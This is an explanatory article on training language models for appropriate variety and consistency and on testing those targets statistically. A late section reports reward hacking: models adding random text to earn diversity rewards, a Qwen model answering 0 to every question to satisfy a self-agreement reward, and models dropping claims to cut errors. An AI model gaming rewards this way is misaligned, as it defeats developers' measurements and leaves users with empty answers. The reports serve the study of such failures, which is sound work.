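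The table shows average results on four sets of mathematics problems. Standard training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Clip-Cov is an existing method for preventing entropy collapse.

| Model and training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
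| Qwen3 4B before training | 24.8% | 61.5% |
| GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% |
| GRPO with the adaptive bonus | 51.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 33.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| GRPO with the adaptive bonus | 55.4% | 76.0% |

For the 8B model, standard training raised accuracy on a single attempt by 13 points but left the chance of at least one success in 32 almost unchanged. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The adaptive bonus improved both figures. Its lead over Clip-Cov was only 0.4 to 1.9 points, so most of the gain seems to come from preventing the collapse rather than from the specific method used.

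Both papers measure success by accuracy in mathematics, and both methods control token entropy, which has the drawbacks described earlier. The methods are useful for keeping a model exploring during training, but they can't apply separate targets for variation in verdicts, facts and plots.

### Rewarding distinct good answers

A reward can instead depend on whether a response differs meaningfully from the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduces DARLING, a method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and multiplies each response's quality score by its average difference from the rest.

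Suppose seven of eight metaphors use a river and one uses a thief, all with a quality of 0.8. Each river metaphor differs from one of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 1/7, or 0.11. The thief metaphor differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.8. Training makes the thief metaphor more common, which lowers its reward, until the two rewards are equal. In a large group with only these two images, this happens when their shares are proportional to their quality. The split is even if both have a quality of 0.8, and 62% river to 38% thief if the thief's quality is 0.5.

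The multiplication gives some protection against nonsense, since a response with zero quality gets no reward however unusual it is. But a poor response with a quality of 0.2 would still get a higher reward than each of the seven good river metaphors, so the developer also needs to set a minimum quality, as in the specifications described earlier.

Jain and colleagues adapted DARLING, which originally used one general measure of difference, to their categories. They had GPT-4o judge difference by the criterion for each prompt's category, such as plot for stories and strategy for design problems. They trained Llama 3.1 8B mainly on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and another model scored the quality of its responses. The table shows the average number of different responses out of five at temperature 1.

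| Training | Design problems | Creative writing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| GRPO, quality only | 1.16 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| DARLING, general measure | 2.52 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| DARLING, measure for each category | 4.46 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

Training for quality alone reduced variety in all three, as expected from the analysis of reward. The category-specific reward more than reversed the loss. The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-4o judged variety in both training and testing, so the model could have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. The researchers describe the experiments as exploratory.

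### Training for stated odds and steady verdicts

Rewarding a model for giving different answers is wrong when the request sets the odds, as with a loaded die or a raffle. Rewarding each answer separately doesn't work either. If a user asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%, and each letter has a fixed reward, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the letter with the higher reward. If the two rewards are equal, every mix of A and B gets the same average reward.

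Adding an entropy bonus solves this in theory. The reward for an answer is the natural logarithm of its intended probability, and the bonus is the entropy of the model's answers, also in natural units. The average reward plus the bonus reaches its maximum, zero, only when the model's probabilities match the intended ones.

| What the model does | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
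| Always A | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| A 90%, B 10% | −0.441 | 0.325 | −0.116 |
| A 70%, B 30% | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | −0.780 | 0.693 | −0.087 |

The entropy must be measured over the answers, since otherwise variety in wording would also earn a bonus. A simpler approach is to fine-tune the model on examples in the right proportions, with A in 70 of every 100 responses to that request. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a model for giving low probabilities to the examples, and the model minimizes that penalty by splitting its probabilities 70/30. With either method, the training has to cover many odds and ways of stating them, or the model may learn only the 70/30 split.

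Refusal decisions and stated facts should stay the same between samples, so the narrowing effect of reward is an advantage here. If a prompt has one right verdict and training rewards only that verdict, the model's probability of giving it moves toward 100%.

However, training progress slows sharply as the model gets close to always giving the right verdict. With two possible verdicts, the average update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right one. This is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely and about 0.01 when the model is right 99% of the time. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes roughly eight times as much training as going from 50% to 99%. Small groups make the problem worse. If a model gives the wrong verdict in 1% of samples, 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong verdict to compare with the right ones. Keeping deviations to at most one in 1,000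 samples may therefore require a check during decoding in addition to training.

A developer without a reliable judge of the right verdict might reward agreement between samples instead. That would make the model more consistent but could also make its errors permanent. If a model refuses a harmless request in 60% of samples, a refusal agrees with another sample 60% of the time and an answer only 40%, so training on agreement would lead the model to refuse every time. Rewarding agreement across different phrasings of a request would address the effects of wording but has the same weakness. It is safer for the developer to decide first what the answer should be and then reward the model for giving it under every phrasing.

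### Combining the methods

No single method suits every kind of request. The table suggests a combination for the five examples used earlier.

| Request | When the model responds | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix? | Settle whether to help, then sample the wording | Reward the right verdict and the necessary warnings |
| What year did this bridge open? | Compare several answers and state any doubt | Reward correct answers and accurate confidence |
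| Should I pay my daughter for good grades? | Ask for the main reasons on each side in every response | Reward coverage within one response |
| Write a story about a lighthouse keeper. | Write several plots and pick one at random | Reward good plots that differ from one another |
| Roll a six-sided die. | Use a random-number function | Train the model to call the function |

The refusal check should come first for every request, since a prompt for a story can also ask for something harmful. Classification comes next, because the remaining instructions depend on it. The steps also require different amounts of computation. A refusal check adds a few percent to the response time, whereas writing five full stories and showing one multiplies the amount of text by five. Writing five one-line plots and developing only the chosen one would produce much less text.

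### When variety spreads to the facts

Prompts and decoding affect only the request at hand, but training changes the weights the model uses for every request. Training a model to vary its stories could therefore make its answers to factual questions vary more too. Jain and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the reward for questions with one correct answer. They multiplied each response's quality score by its similarity to the other responses instead of its difference from them.

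Training Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for sameness on facts and variety elsewhere didn't work. The model gave an average of 1.45 different answers in five samples before training and 3.89 after. When it was trained on a second set of prompts, chosen to cover the categories more evenly, the average was 3.68.

The reward for variety was not the main cause, though, since training for quality alone had already raised the number of different factual answers to 4.00. DARLING with its general measure raised it to 4.26. The reversed reward may have helped slightly, but most of the increase remained.

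One possible explanation is that the model learned to guess. Before training, it was right on only about 3% of the factual test questions, yet its answers rarely varied, as one would expect if it often said it didn't know. A reward model that can't check obscure facts might score a confident guess higher than an admission of not knowing, and guesses vary more between samples. Negative quality scores could also have contributed. Llama's factual answers had an average score of about −0.95 before training, and multiplying a negative score by a larger number lowers it. Unless the training first shifted the scores above zero, the reversed reward would have penalized answers for being similar.

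Keeping the model closer to its starting point reduced the problem. Jain and colleagues also trained the model without any reward for variety, with either a weak penalty for moving away from the original model or one ten times stronger. They used both GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows the number of different answers to factual questions at temperature 0.5; the untrained model gave 1.19.

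| Training method | Weak penalty | Tenfold stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.55 | 2.19 |
| DPO | 3.09 | 1.43 |

DPO with the stronger penalty also raised the number of different creative responses from 1.91 to 2.71, so stories can become more varied without facts becoming equally erratic. All the DARLING runs used the weak penalty, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger one would protect facts while the model learns to vary its stories.

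## Testing whether the targets are met

A few good responses don't show that a model meets its targets. If a model gives the wrong verdict in 1% of samples, there is a 90% chance that ten samples will all be correct. A developer needs enough samples, a reliable way to sort them, and a pass mark chosen in advance.

### A test in seven steps

1. Choose the prompts. For each kind of request, draw several hundred at random from real use, and keep some of them away from anyone who trains the model.
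2. Fix the settings. Use the model version, temperature, hidden instructions, safety classifier and interface that users get, and record the date.
3. Decide on the number of samples, the sorting rule and the pass mark before drawing anything.
4. Draw each sample in a new session, with the prompts in random order.
5. Sort the samples into answer classes, and check each one against the quality condition.
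6. Estimate the quantity that the target limits, with its margin of error.
7. Compare the two. The model passes if the whole margin is on the right side of the target and fails if the whole margin is on the wrong side. If the target falls inside the margin, the result is undecided, and the developer needs a larger test with new samples.

In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) ran a small test of this kind. They put 79 questions to the free websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each, clearing the browser's cache every time. Two thoracic surgeons then decided whether all five answers would leave a patient with the same understanding. Between 70 and 76 of the questions passed, depending on the assistant. Requiring all five answers to agree is strict, but five samples can still miss an occasional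 deviation, as in the hospital cases that Landon and colleagues tested.

The margin of error depends on what the result is meant to describe. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set has a larger margin of error, because another draw of questions might have been easier or harder. A developer who wants to predict how the model will treat its users needs the estimate for the wider set.

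### How many samples a ceiling needs

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent sample, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 samples without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A few failures don't rule out a pass, but they call for more samples:

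| Failures seen | 95% upper bound after 300 samples | Samples needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Small tests often fail good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 300 samples. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. A test that allows three failures in 773 samples raises these chances to 46% and 99%.

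Confirming that a single prompt meets the ceiling suggested earlier for safety verdicts, one deviation in 1,000 samples, takes about 3,000 samples with no deviations. To show that 99% of prompts meet it, a tester would need about 300 randomly chosen prompts that all pass, or 900,000 samples in total. A smaller test sends 3,000 different prompts once each. If every verdict is right, the average failure rate is below 0.1%. This is a much weaker guarantee, because up to 10% of prompts could still have a failure rate above 1%. When the first few tokens settle the verdict, developers who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a refusal without sampling.

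Testing random choices also takes many samples. The target for a die roll allowed a total variation distance of 0.02 from equal probabilities. By chance alone, a fair die has an average distance of 0.09 after 100 rolls and 0.02 after 2,000. After 20,000 rolls the average falls to about 0.006, which is small enough to judge whether the model meets the target.

### Correcting the entropy estimate

The simplest estimate of answer entropy puts the observed shares straight into the formula. It is too low on average, because a small sample misses some rare answers. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the main part of the error as

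(*K* − 1) / (2*n*) nats

where *K* is the number of answer classes and *n* the number of samples. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model chooses evenly among 20 plots for a lighthouse story. Its entropy is 4.32 bits, just above the floor of 4.3. With 50 stories, the test underestimates entropy by an average of 19/100 = 0.19 nats, or 0.27 bits. It therefore gives about 4.05 bits, equivalent to 16.5 plots, and the model appears to fail. With 500 stories, the error is only 0.03 bits. When the target is a ceiling, as it is for facts and verdicts, the same underestimate makes the model's answers look steadier than they are, so it may pass when it should fail.

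The Miller–Madow correction adds (*K* − 1)/(2*n*) to the estimate, where *K* is the number of classes that appeared in the sample. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies it to sets of five answers, where the correction is 0.1 nats if two classes appeared. The correction can't count classes that never appeared, so *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The method starts by estimating the chance that the next answer will belong to a new class, using the share of sampled answers whose class appeared exactly once.

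In the earlier example, an assistant placed a painter's birth in Ghent four times, Bruges three times, Antwerp twice and Liège once. One of the ten answers, Liège, appeared only once, so there is roughly a 10% chance that the next answer will name a fifth place. The simple estimate of entropy is 1.85 bits. The Miller–Madow correction gives 2.06 bits, and the Chao–Shen estimator, which uses the ecologists' method, gives 2.10. With the Chao–Shen estimate, the effective number of answers rises from 3.6 to about 4.3.

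McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections with five open models and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from 10 samples with a reference based on 100. The simple estimate was too low on average. Their own correction, which also uses how strongly the answers imply one another, was closest to the reference in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

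Ten samples can't confirm a floor of 4.3 bits under the simple estimate, because ten different answers give only 3.3 bits. The ecologists' method gives no estimate when every answer appears once. Counting pairs is a good alternative for stories. Fifty stories form 1,225 pairs, and the share of pairs with the same plot estimates the agreement rate without bias. Entropy in bits is never less than −log₂ of the true agreement rate, so a true rate below 5% meets the floor. Twenty equally likely plots would give a rate of 5%, or about 61 matching pairs.

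### A few bad prompts or a small risk everywhere

As with refusals, an average failure rate of 3% across 1,000 prompts can mean that 30 prompts always fail or that every prompt fails 3% of the time. A quick way to tell which is to run each prompt once and then rerun the ones that failed.

| | 30 prompts always fail | Every prompt fails 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures when each prompt runs once | 30 | About 30 |
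| Failures when those prompts run again | 30 | About 1 |
| Prompts with a failure in 20 samples | 30 | About 456 |
| Failure rate after a majority vote of three | 3% | 0.3% |

If the failures are concentrated, someone should read the 30 prompts and look for a common cause, such as a topic missing from the training data or a rule that puts them in the wrong category. Asking the model again won't help. If the failures are spread across many prompts, the developer needs a remedy that works on every request, such as a vote, a check during decoding or further training. Most models will have some failures of each kind.

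NIST uses a statistical model to split the variance in test results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On questions about small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some than on others. On questions about whether an argument was valid, more of the variance came from inconsistency on the same question.

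Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied creative work in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each. The table shows the sources of variance in the originality and number of the ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
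|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Version of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A developer who tried each prompt once could easily mistake chance variation in the number of ideas for an effect of the prompt. The 10.6% for originality probably understates how much individual ideas vary, because each response's score is an average over about 48 ideas.

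### More prompts or more samples of each

Repeated samples of one prompt tend to get the same verdict, so they add less information about the average than new prompts do. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), *k* samples of one prompt are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two samples of the same prompt. It is 1 if each prompt always fails or always passes, and 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate. The table shows three ways to spend 3,000 samples when the average failure rate is 3% and ρ is 0.3.

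| Prompts | Samples of each | Standard error of the average (percentage points) | Chance of catching a 5% failure rate on a tested prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 30 | 100 | 1.7 | 99% |

Research on ordinary benchmarks usually favors adding prompts over repeating them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first and then on different wordings. *GYROval* (2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. But these results are about estimating an average or a stable score, so a test of consistency still has to repeat prompts.

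Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose repeating only some of the tasks. They estimated a model's average over 880 programming tasks with five runs each from only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They ran every task once and repeated 220 tasks chosen at random. If the two runs of a repeated task rarely disagree, the missing runs probably wouldn't have changed the average much, so the margin of error can be narrower. The margin was narrower than with 1,100 runs picked at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%. The pairs also give a direct estimate of the disagreement rate. If none of the 220 pairs disagreed, the rate would be below about 1.4%.

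To find the erratic prompts as well, a tester could send 1,000 prompts five times each, then take 100 more samples of every prompt whose answers varied. A prompt whose answers deviate 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of producing a deviation in the first five samples, so the second round should also include some randomly chosen prompts whose first five answers agreed. The tester should estimate each prompt's rate from the second round alone, because some prompts are selected after deviating unusually often by chance, and including their first-round samples would overstate their rates.

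### Repeatability and reproducibility in medicine

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* adapts definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between runs under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. The conditions in this study were five prompts that told the model to reason about a patient in different ways, for example by listing possible diagnoses first or by updating probabilities as evidence came in. Each property has one measure based on meaning and one based on token probabilities:

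| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Semantic repeatability | Average similarity between the embeddings of responses to one prompt |
| Internal repeatability | 1 minus the average token entropy, as a share of its maximum |
| Semantic reproducibility | Average the embeddings for each prompt, then compare the averages |
| Internal reproducibility | 1 minus the average gap between the prompts' token entropies, as a share of the maximum |

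All four scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most consistent. The similarity measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, so the researchers add 1 and halve the result.

The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B on 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. Each model answered every question and case 100 times with each of five prompts, for a total of 912,000 responses. Scores varied less across prompts for the real cases than for the exam questions. The prompt about updating probabilities made the meaning of GPT-4's answers more repeatable. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets, but the scores don't measure competence.

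On the exam questions, GPT-4's repeatability did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses under four of the five prompts. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, right diagnoses had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility was not significantly linked to accuracy. The accuracy labels came from an earlier study of GPT-4, so the comparison may miss some of the connection between consistency and accuracy in the new runs.

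The distinction between the two properties is useful for any kind of request, but the measures can miss inconsistent answers. If a model diagnoses meningitis in half of its responses and migraine in the other half, whichever prompt it gets, the average embeddings are nearly identical across prompts, so semantic reproducibility is nearly perfect. Internal reproducibility compares only how uncertain the model is, so its score is perfect even if one prompt always leads to meningitis and another always leads to migraine, with equal certainty. Sorting the diagnoses into answer classes would reveal both problems.

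### Embeddings that miss a reversal

Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim had surgeons compare the answers because similar texts can differ in clinically important ways. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that was meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original. The program missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Those two sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the program flagged only pairs below 0.60. The same pair would score 0.98 out of 1 on the rescaled medical measure.

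Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction. Because embeddings respond strongly to shared words, they can rate the reversal as closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase that replaces nearly every word. The program did worst on changes such as "must" to "should" and on altered quantities. However, Frias's test sets were small, and the best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. Before using embeddings, a tester should check them on pairs that differ only in the verdict, dose or date that matters.

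Very high similarity between two texts doesn't show that they support the same claims. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), four models' answers had average similarities above 99% to reference summaries, but only 3 to 9% of the answers implied the reference, according to a program that checks whether one text implies another.

### When the judge is wrong

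A judge model that reads the responses avoids some of these problems but makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good responses. If a model fails in 100 of 10,000 samples, the judge flags 90 real failures and 198 good responses. The reported failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that, for failures, becomes

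true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%. The judge's two rates have to be estimated from responses that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 200 labelled good responses, a false alarm rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labelled set is small.

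For rare failures, it is better to have people read all 288 flagged responses, to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest. If a sample of 300 unflagged responses contains no failures, the judge has probably missed failures in fewer than 1% of all unflagged responses. That estimate is still too loose to confirm a ceiling of 1%, so strict ceilings require people to read more responses.

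As with Larsen's flip rates, random errors by the judge can make a steady model look inconsistent. Sending the judge the same stored responses twice measures this noise, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Other judges may not make the same mistakes. Messing had three models judge 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings and making every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as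 the original setup.

### Dependent samples and changing models

The rule of 3/*n* assumes independent samples. Samples aren't independent if the software reuses a seed, returns a stored answer or lets the model see an earlier conversation. Some systems reuse stored answers for sufficiently similar questions, so a consistency test may measure the storage instead of the model. Closely related prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If 300 samples come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 158 independent samples, and no failures among them supports an upper limit of 1.9% on the failure rate instead of 1%. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) accounts for this correlation with a regression method for repeated measurements of the same question.

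The model can also change during or after the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked token probabilities from commercial services every hour and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (addresses through which software reaches a model) run by seven providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The providers didn't confirm the changes, so some may be false alarms.

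A developer can watch for such changes by sending the same probe prompts before, during and after each test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts and a statistical test that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost by using only the first token of each response. Small changes still take many samples to detect. A developer needs about 770 samples before a change and 770 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%.

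Monitoring must measure variety as well as accuracy. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case studied by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Meeting a target in name only

Training can improve a score without producing the behavior the developer wanted. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for varying its responses. The model learned to give the right answer and then add random text. When the researchers counted variety only in responses that resembled the prompt, it added random text on the prompt's topic instead.

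Other measures of variety have similar weaknesses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* rewarded unusual four-word sequences on mathematics problems, and the model often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), training for diversity made separate runs look more different because each repeated its own nonsense words. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewarded varied names. The model could raise this reward by changing how many names it used, so the paper also tested a penalty for stories with unusually many or few names.

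A model can just as easily pass a consistency test without giving correct answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was rewarded when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own samples. The model eventually gave 0 as its final answer to every question, and because all its samples agreed, they all earned the full reward. In one response, its working correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sugar, but its final answer was still 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern, with agreement rising suddenly as accuracy collapsed.

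A vague answer can meet a consistency target without being wrong. An assistant that always says a bridge opened "in the early twentieth century" has an answer entropy of zero, but it doesn't tell the user the year. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to make fewer false claims, and the models learned to make fewer claims of any kind. Multiplying the number of claims per response by the share that were correct shows how much accurate information was left. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

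| Test | Correct claims before training | Correct claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore, answered from memory | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| LongFact, answered from memory | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Facts Grounding, answered from a supplied document | 7.1 | 3.9 |

The share of correct claims rose on all three tests, but users got more correct information only on the first. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep responses from shrinking, and each had drawbacks.

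### Checks that catch this

A quality score that rewards useful detail would expose most of these tricks if it comes from people or from a judge that played no part in training. Samples still need to be compared with each other, however, because contradictory answers can each score well. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), two of Claude 4.7's answers about whether HTTPS makes a website safe each scored at least 9 for quality. One said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the domain, and the other said that it guarantees only encryption.

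Changing the prompt without changing the right answer can expose empty consistency. Ding, for example, found that GPT-4.1's agreement depended on the order of the options. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) shuffled, removed and replaced the wrong options in medical exam questions to create 26 versions of each. When GPT-4o got credit for a question only if it answered every version correctly, its accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points. MedLlama3's ordinary score was similar to GPT-4o's, but adjusting for inconsistency cut it by more than half.

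*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) looks for pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning where the model refuses one and accepts the other. It uses embeddings to decide which prompts are equivalent. Given Frias's results, people should check the pairs, since a question about how to prevent a poisoning may have almost the same embedding as one about how to cause it.

Testing on prompts not used in training shows whether a change carries over to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models whose mathematics training had collapsed. When the reward had favored certainty or low token entropy, their performance on programming and general questions also changed. When it had favored majority agreement, performance on other tasks stayed about the same, because the models had mainly learned to put the same wrong answer in the final-answer box. Tests on other tasks can miss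 this second kind of collapse, so a developer also needs to measure accuracy on the trained task.

After training for more varied stories, the developer should repeat the tests for facts, harmful requests and harmless requests, because variety often rises or falls on many tasks together. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a model with little diversity on one task tends to have little on all of them. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, factual answers became more erratic after training meant to vary only other kinds of response.

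Using the same prompts before and after training makes a small decline easier to detect. Suppose that, of 200 safety prompts, 12 met their ceiling only before training and two met it only after. The pass rate fell by 5 percentage points. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The developer should therefore find out what changed in the answers to those 12 prompts before releasing the model.
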